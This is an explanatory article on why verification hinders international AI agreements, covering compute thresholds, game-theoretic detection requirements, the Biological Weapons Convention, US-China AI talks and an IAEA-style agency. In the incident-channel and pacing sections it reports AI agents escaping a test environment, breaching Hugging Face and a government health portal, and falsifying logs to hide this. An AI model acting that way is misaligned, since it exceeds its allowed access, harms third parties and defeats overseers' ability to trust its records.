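# Verification as an Obstacle to International Agreements on AI

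## What verification means and why it became a live question for AI

In international politics, verification is any process the parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others are complying. The term is used mainly in arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about inspecting each other's missiles. In the 2020s, researchers, AI companies and some officials began to discuss similar agreements on artificial intelligence, in which governments would promise to report large AI projects, test powerful systems before using them, or slow development together. Most of these proposals face the objection that a government gives something up by keeping such a promise and wants to know that its rival is doing the same.

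*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that whether states can reach agreements on AI at all may depend on how well they can check compliance. It compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Its historical example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. New ways of checking missiles had appeared toward the end of the Cold War, widening the range of deals the two superpowers could realistically make.

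### Two states and a list of training runs

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. (A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model.) Every few months, each gives the other a list of its large runs, stating where and when each took place and how big it was. Each state may build whatever it likes as long as it lists these runs.

Transparency means making information available, as A does when it hands over its list. B does not yet know whether the list is true, so it turns to monitoring, which means collecting its own information from satellite photographs, intelligence sources or inspectors whom A admits to its computing sites. Verification is the judgment B then reaches by comparing that information with A's declaration.

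B has to decide whether A described the declared runs accurately and whether A left any out. Checking a declared run is easier because B knows where to look. To conclude that no undeclared run took place, B must rule out sites it may never have heard of, and finding no violations at a hundred sites doesn't prove that there are none at another. Harack and colleagues count the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements.

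The more B trusts A, the less evidence it will demand, but no amount of inspection removes the need for trust entirely. Ronald Reagan's slogan "trust, but verify" has also been used in AI policy, in a somewhat different sense. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025) describes how a California working group endorsed the phrase, and how the state's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, turned it into disclosure duties. Companies must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They face fines if they break their published frameworks, and the law protects whistleblowers. Disclosure can be quite effective in that setting because a government with courts stands behind it, but no such authority exists over A and B.

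Enforcement is how parties respond when they find another party in breach. If B concludes that A hid a run, it might protest, impose sanctions or leave the agreement. Verification and enforcement can fail separately. B may detect the hidden run but have no response that hurts A, or it may have powerful sanctions available but never detect the run.

In writing on verification, the "prover" is the state that tries to show its compliance, and the "verifier" is the state or body that examines the evidence. In the declared-run agreement, A and B are each both prover and verifier. An international agency could also act as verifier for both.

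The verifier has two broad ways of getting evidence. National technical means are satellites, intelligence and other monitoring that needs no cooperation from the observed state. Cooperative verification needs that state's consent, as with inspections or measuring devices inside a data centre. Satellites could provide much of the evidence about missiles in silos. How much they would help B depends on what a training run looks like from outside.

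### Chips, operations and thresholds

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers a little at each step. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Large-scale training and inference take place in data centres, buildings that house thousands of chips along with their power supply and cooling. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the chips and the calculations they perform.

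Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying decimal numbers). A compute threshold is a limit stated in this unit. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill but warned that this threshold might miss some powerful models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the company's own proposal for US rules, published in June 2026, set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. Any compute threshold can miss powerful models because it measures only the computation used in training, and as methods improve, the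 same amount of computation produces a more capable model.

A threshold is attractive because large runs need large installations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach the California threshold. A hundred thousand such chips would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, and longer in practice because chips seldom run at their full rated speed. A state that wants to finish within months therefore needs thousands of chips, which occupy buildings, draw a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers.

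Algorithms and data are much harder to track than hardware. A better training method may fit on a few pages or in one researcher's head, and someone can copy it without leaving a trace that a foreign inspector could find. Harack and colleagues therefore build their schemes around hardware. Compute is physical, so limits on it are easier to verify than limits on the other main inputs to AI, and both training and inference require it.

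An inspector can count chips, but A's promise was about what the chips were doing. A columnist in The New Indian Express notes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. B might learn from satellites that A owns a site big enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not whether A had carried one out. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that national technical means can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power but give no reliable picture of its computations. B therefore needs A's cooperation to verify what A's chips have computed.

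Verification also needs something definite to check. Two governments could argue for years about whether either had met a goal like "slow down". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how to turn such goals into concrete, checkable claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* gives some examples: that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training, or that the model running on them is a particular one that has passed agreed tests. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds tools for checking such claims, so it has a stake in the demand for them, but its examples are useful because each has a yes-or-no answer.

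### From the 2023 pause letter to "pacing"

Calls to slow AI down came before interest in verifying a slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the labs kept going because none could be confident that the others would pause.

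That is probably part of the explanation, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones then available. A lab that sees no use in pausing doesn't get as far as worrying about whether it could check on its rivals.

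By the summer of 2026, some leading labs saw a use for verification. AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems. In June, Anthropic argued that developers should have a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause if that process outran society's ability to manage it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the startup Hugging Face.

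About a week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning to slow it on purpose. The signatories said that no company or country does this alone because each is under intense competitive pressure not to. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

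The letter's statement does not use the word "verification", and the signatories did not define the tools. But verification matters here because competitive pressure eases only for a company or country that can see the others slowing too. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, commented that the idea works only if it is done internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

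Company responses were warm but mostly noncommittal. Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", and that Meta declined to comment. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and cited this as evidence that it was "pacing model development", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

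A two-week pause at one company differs from what the letter's signatories had asked for, and Anthropic drew that distinction on 31 August. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), pacing within a company means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, which managers can decide to do on their own. Pacing across the whole field requires coordination between industry and government, and should be "legible and verifiable". The company said the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". The word "lawful" matters because some of the coordination that would help is legally difficult for competing companies, as Amodei acknowledges, and would need government support.

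The best-known statement of the opposite view came on 8 September from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who was due to lead the American side in AI talks with China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said at a Breitbart News event in Washington, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interpreted the remarks as aimed at Americans who object to new data centres near their homes, so he was not answering the letter point by point. His argument is also about China's incentives, and better inspection alone would not refute it.

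Amodei's essay followed later that month and proposed three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Evaluators inside an American company help with the domestic steps but much less with the international one, since the Chinese government would have to believe evaluators whom an American company had let in, and the US government would want equivalent access in China.

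The checks that have since taken shape are domestic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. In December signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The reported terms give other states no way to check anything. The US–China dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

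One small, real example is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). The announcement is a form of transparency. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), who may be able to monitor whether the company keeps to its schedule. To judge whether the delay was real, an official in Beijing would have to rely on the announcement, the evaluators' word, and whatever Chinese intelligence could find out.

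People in this debate often confuse the question of why verification keeps coming up, across proposals that ask very different things of states, with the question of how much it matters compared with secrecy, weak penalties, rivalry and lack of political will. Verification could easily come up often without being the main obstacle. If Bessent is right about China, there would be no agreement for even a flawless inspection system to verify. If he is wrong, the lack of such a system may be what keeps two willing governments from signing.

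## When an agreement needs verification and when it does not

In the example of the two lists, each state promised only to declare what it built. Suppose that the same two states now promise something more costly, which is to train no model above an agreed size. The usual case for verifying such a promise goes like this:

- Restraint is costly. Each state gives up models that might strengthen its economy or its armed forces.
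- Restraint by one side alone is worse for that side than no restraint at all, because it pays the cost and also falls behind.
- Each state gains by cheating in secret while the other complies.
- Promises alone are not credible, because a state that intended to cheat would make the same promise.
- Each state must therefore be able to detect cheating by the other, or it will not sign.

The claims about cost, falling behind and secret gain together describe a prisoner's dilemma. The claim about promises belongs to a wider literature on why states fail to make deals that would benefit both, for which James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is a standard reference. Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of the answer is that each government has private information about its own strength and intentions, and often gains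 by misrepresenting it. Another part is the commitment problem. No authority above states can hold them to a bargain, so if one side will later gain from breaking a deal, the other may refuse it even though both would prefer it to fighting.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite Fearon when they apply this reasoning to AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They write that international agreements require verification, then make the weaker claim that nations might be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. The weaker claim is more defensible, since states do sign agreements they cannot check. Wasil and colleagues add that detection should be early, before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that a violation would very probably come to light.

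Inspection helps with private information, but Fearon's commitment problem can persist even when nothing is hidden. In one of the article's examples, a declining state attacks a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its greater strength later. This can happen even if the declining state measures its rival's growth perfectly well. An AI agreement with verification against secret cheating could fail in the same way if a state could withdraw openly, finish a forbidden model and win before anyone else caught up.

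### How likely detection has to be

This example uses invented numbers to show how much detection the argument requires. Each number is the value a government places on an outcome, with A's value first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by racing in secret, so secret cheating gains A an extra g = 1. If B catches A in time, B starts racing too and both end up with 2. Detection therefore costs A an amount L = 1, again measured against compliance. Let p be the chance that B catches A in time. On average, cheating then changes A's position by

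(1 − p)g − pL

A does better by complying when this is negative, which means when

p > g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 1, B needs a better than 50% chance of catching A. Now suppose the forbidden model would give A a lasting military lead, and A values this outcome at 12 instead of 4. The gain g rises to 9, and B needs a better than 90% chance. The required chance of detection rises with the gain from cheating, which is awkward for AI agreements because the people who most want limits on advanced models tend to be those who expect them to be extraordinarily powerful.

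The timing of detection matters a great deal. Suppose inspectors eventually uncover 90% of violations, but half of those only after the violator has trained and used the model. The chance of catching a violator in time is then 45%, which is too low even in the easy case where g and L are equal.

The formula also shows why a half-hearted party is hard to police. In this example nobody fines A, so if B catches it cheating, A loses only the agreement itself. L therefore measures how much A prefers the agreement to an open race. If A barely prefers it, with L = 0.1, deterring it from taking even the small prize of g = 1 requires a detection chance of about 91%. If A doesn't prefer it at all, L is zero and only a perfect inspection system is enough. Penalties can raise L if someone is able and willing to impose them, and raising it from 1 to 9 brings the 90% requirement back down to 50%.

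Besides A's temptation to cheat, B has to consider the risk of being fooled. In the table, B gets 1 if it restrains while A secretly races, and 2 in an open race. Without inspections, B should sign only if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to comply. If being fooled would be catastrophic for B, with a payoff of −7 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 90%. High stakes therefore make cheating harder to deter and increase the confidence a country needs in the other side before signing.

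Real governments do not know p and don't calculate this way, but the illustration still helps show what would have to be different for an agreement to need little checking.

### Where the premises fail

In a coordination agreement, no party gains by cheating. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road because driving on the other side would endanger them. Pilots and air traffic controllers use common phrases, and radio operators respect common frequencies, for much the same reason. The parties may argue for a long time about which rule to choose, but once they have chosen, each has an interest in following it. A shared definition of an "AI incident" would be a coordination agreement, at least until a government wanted to conceal an incident.

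In a stag hunt, no party gains by secretly cheating either, but the agreement can still fail if parties fear that others will cheat. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare too.

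An AI race becomes a stag hunt if both governments believe that it will probably end with a system nobody controls. In the table, joint restraint might then be worth 4 to each side and racing alone only 3. The gain from cheating would now be −1, so A would comply even if B could not catch it cheating. A would still race if it expected B to race. With these numbers, A does better by restraining if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

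In a stag hunt, A and B need reassurance more than policing. Reassurance also takes evidence, but each state has a reason to volunteer it, because it wants its rival to see that it is complying. The states can still need strong evidence. If restraining alone would be disastrous for A, with a payoff of −7, A must be more than 90% confident that B will restrain itself too before restraint makes sense.

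Which game the United States and China are playing depends on what their leaders believe, which is hard to judge from outside. President Trump said in September 2026 that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A president who thinks he is winning a valuable race has the incentives of the prisoner's dilemma, and may even prefer the race to any agreement. Xi Jinping's call in November for AI to remain always under human control would fit a stag hunt better, but he gave up nothing by making it.

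A large lead could in principle reduce the need for verification. If country B starts a year behind country A, a secret project of a few months may not let B overtake, so A can accept slower detection. B has no such margin if A cheats. Trump draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the lead, that the country in front has no reason to share or slow down.

One-sided restraint is better than none when a commitment benefits a state whatever its rival does. For example, a government has reason to keep criminals from stealing its most dangerous models even if the rival government is careless with its own. A rival's breach of such a commitment may harm the state, but it doesn't give the state a reason to break the commitment too.

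The claim that promises are not credible is harder to answer. States deal with each other for decades, and a government that breaks one agreement may find no partners for the next. Concern for reputation can therefore partly replace enforcement by a court. But cheating damages a reputation only if someone notices it, so a state that hopes to cheat secretly has little to fear.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

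The Biological Weapons Convention is evidence that agreements do not always require verification. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no body to check compliance. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

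The US government could accept the Biological Weapons Convention without verification because it expected to lose very little. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before the treaty existed and without waiting for the Soviet Union. Advisers had argued that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Other countries had almost no need to verify American compliance because Nixon's government saw little to gain from cheating.

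Soviet leaders signed the same text but judged the gain differently. Soon afterwards they set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the largest biological weapons programme in history. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly the next year, a senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

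Other governments did find evidence, the first of it within about five years of the treaty taking effect, but they had no way to settle the question while it mattered. The Soviet programme ran for most of two decades, so the chance of catching it in time, p in the formula, was close to zero.

Without inspections, an honest party also could not show that it was honest. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he toured their former sites in 1991 and found nothing. How much that belief influenced Soviet policy is hard to tell, and it was a convenient belief. But it is the sort of fear that prevents cooperation in a stag hunt, and a verification system might have reduced it.

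A verification body might not have prevented the violation, because biological weapons programmes use the same equipment as vaccine plants and fit into ordinary laboratories. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than most treaty bodies, but it still took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit that it had run an offensive programme. Parties to the Convention negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001. The Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

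Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. That is an achievement, though many of these countries would probably not have built such weapons anyway. The treaty worked poorly against a party that wanted the weapons and thought it could hide them. An agreement to limit the training of AI models would be more vulnerable to this problem because both leading AI powers value what they would be giving up.

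### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

The AI arrangements the United States and China have reached require very little verification. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports little further cooperation until the spring of 2026.

Verifying the 2024 statement would mean inspecting nuclear command systems, which are among the most closely guarded secrets in either country. The statement can probably hold without inspections because keeping to it is mostly in each state's interest, whatever the other does. A leader who lets software make the launch decision gives up control of the country's own arsenal, and doing so would be no more attractive if a rival did it too.

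A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders is a partial exception, because it may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s, although its designers kept people in the decision chain. If one side came to fear such an attack, it might care less about keeping humans in control, and the other side would have no way of seeing the change.

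The statement also covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow either country to use AI to interpret radar data or recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's warning would still count as being in control under the statement. But it can give officials in both countries a public position to cite when someone proposes automating a launch, and give diplomats a starting point for something more detailed.

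A broader understanding followed at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the rule from that interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. An automated air-defence system that fires on a single drone might break the first version, but the second would hardly apply to it.

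VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contains Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it doesn't mention military operations. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Volny.centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve an entire operation or a person would have to confirm each strike. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

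The incentives under the November understanding are quite different from those under the 2024 statement, even though it looks like an extension of that statement. Speed is an advantage in battle, and human approval of each step takes time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. American commanders would have the same reason to want faster decisions. A state that quietly removed the human could gain at the expense of a rival that did not. All the premises of the argument for verification therefore apply, although the rule is too vague for anyone to verify.

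For now, the two militaries can use the understanding to discuss which decisions count as major, and each leader can use it to restrain his own commanders. But it gives neither side grounds to rely on the other's restraint. Liao, who agrees with the aim, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working some out would be a sensible start, because they would show which uses of AI most need a rule.

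### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have gone further in setting up ways to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold an official AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that after Xi's visit to Washington in September, they announced that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, that another round would take place in November, and that they would open a channel for AI-related incidents.

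The United States and China did not issue a common text. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry kept calling the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". The name itself is unimportant, but the difference shows how two governments can give different accounts of the same agreement without either being in breach, because there is no shared document to consult.

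The Hugging Face break-in made the purpose of the channel clearer. VOA reported that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. The channel would let Washington tell them what had happened.

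A communication channel is close to a coordination agreement. It can exist without inspectors because both governments want it to work in a crisis and neither gains much by secretly leaving its end unstaffed. The messages sent through it do need verification, because a state that had launched a deliberate attack would also call to say that it was an accident. To make an honest explanation believable, the caller would have to supply evidence, such as the name of the company whose agents were responsible and the agents' activity records. The Hugging Face case adds a complication, because a government could in good faith pass on records that its own country's AI agents had falsified.

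Incentives to report also vary with the incident. If an AI agent breaks into another country's hospital, its home government wants to explain before the other side retaliates. There is less reason to report a dangerous model that escapes inside a company's own network and does no damage abroad, because the report would be embarrassing and might reveal what the company can do. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. Later that year states concluded a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. That obligation is easier to rely on than a similar one for AI would be, because neighbours can measure radiation that crosses their borders, while many AI incidents would leave no trace that other countries could detect.

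A government that wants to report an incident has to learn of it first. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring the major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need short deadlines, since the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows would be far too long for a channel that is supposed to calm a crisis.

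The governments had settled few of these details by the autumn. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported in September that the channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the two leaders.

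Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose making the channel a standing body. It would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and hold consultations after an incident. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

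The maritime talks are a good model but also a warning. The Chinese and US militaries met in Shanghai in the same week as their leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and reviewed how their rules for encounters had worked over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But China suspended these talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Either government can break off regular meetings to show displeasure, and this tends to happen when tension is high and the meetings would be most useful. A separate emergency line, staffed by technical officials and kept out of such disputes, might work better.

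The consultations after an incident are the part of the proposal closest to verification. Each side would ask the other to explain what happened and could compare the answer with its own evidence. Over several incidents, officials would learn whose explanations are reliable, but they would learn nothing about training runs that caused no incident.

Expectations for November were modest. Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

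The only known results of the November talks are the unwritten understanding on military decisions and a promise of guardrails, so far without details. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a notable change for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China, but he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concluded that the trip had led mostly to agreements to keep talking. A separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but in early December it was still unclear whether that round had taken place.

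Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already have been close to the most the relationship allows. He also thinks dialogue can build some confidence by helping each government understand the risks. If he is right about the limits, only agreements that need little checking are possible for now, which raises the question of how much they could achieve.

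### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese AI policy, makes the most developed case for working without verification. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The important decisions would be domestic, and binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

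The argument for verification does not apply here because neither side restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint, so neither can be cheated. If China fails to test its models for the ability to design pathogens, the United States is in more danger, but it has no reason to stop testing its own.

Talks between the American and Chinese governments could help each side improve safety, for example by sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. American researchers have more experience with such tests, while China has spent four years building a system for registering and testing models before release. The talks could also show each government what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders on both sides will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win.

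Sharing tests is risky because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan's rule is to share techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety in such percentages yet, so officials would have to rely on judgment. Where direct technical exchange seems too dangerous, he would move the conversation to general approaches to testing.

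Sheehan thinks American and Chinese officials can't simply believe each other when they say they take a risk very seriously, but that a long technical conversation makes it fairly clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem and worked on safeguards. That seems right, since detailed knowledge is difficult to fake in front of experts. But such knowledge is only evidence of understanding, and a government can understand a danger very well and still run the risk. Sheehan acknowledges this and would combine what officials learn in the talks with an analysis of the other side's interests.

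In a stag hunt, two governments that both feared losing control of AI, and each suspected the other of recklessness, might become more cautious after seeing serious work on the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, seeing that work would change much less, because a government that expected to gain from racing would keep racing even after learning that its rival was competent and careful.

The approach therefore works only for measures that serve each country's own interest. It can plausibly spread better tests and some safeguards, especially cheap ones. But it gives neither government a reason to accept a delay it would refuse if acting alone, and the signatories of the pacing letter were asking for tools to make that kind of delay possible. Sheehan acknowledges that the approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

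He also rules out extending it to let China offer more safety work in return for looser American controls on chip exports, arguing that safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted. This worry is reasonable for research, where effort is hard to measure. It is less convincing for a limit on the size of training runs, where a government's motives matter little if others can check what its data centres have computed.

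## What the main proposals ask to have verified

Most of the agreements that researchers and campaigners have proposed would demand much more of governments than an emergency line or an exchange of safety tests. Some proposals call for an international inspectorate, and others for a ten-year halt to making certain chips. Under any of these agreements, the parties would need to know whether the others were complying, but what they would have to observe varies widely.

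*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that rely on controlling AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They divide verification into three tasks that can succeed or fail separately: making sure that monitored sites do nothing forbidden, making sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that already exist elsewhere.

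### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI wrote that AI projects above some level of capability or computing power would eventually need an international authority to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed an IAEA equivalent (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field.

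The IAEA's checks are called safeguards, and they work rather like a bank audit. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. At each plant the books should balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 90 kg. It should have 410 kg left. If inspectors measure only 409 kg, either 1 kg is missing or there was a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, so a 1 kg gap would need an explanation but would not be cause for alarm. Seals and cameras on the stores save inspectors from remeasuring everything on every visit.

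Accounting covers only what the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the civilian sites the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's member states approved a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it give inspectors access to more places at short notice and let them take environmental samples, such as dust that may carry traces of undeclared work.

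An AI agency would need something to inventory. Models are a poor choice because someone can copy one without anything going missing. Chips are not much better, because a forbidden training run does not use them up, so counting them would not reveal it.

The closest equivalent to a plutonium balance is probably a balance of chip time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 70 million of them, 2 million are left over, though many of those may be idle time. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the leftover hours would be enough for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector could accept that gap when enforcing California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it is only 7% of a run that size, but not when enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would leave room for seven forbidden runs.

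Much of the criticism of the nuclear model is about this difficulty of finding something to count. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval republished in Russian, argues that nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, whereas private companies build most AI, under commercial pressure and for use in almost every industry. Digi24's summary of the essay, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Once a company has published a model for download, no agency can count the copies.

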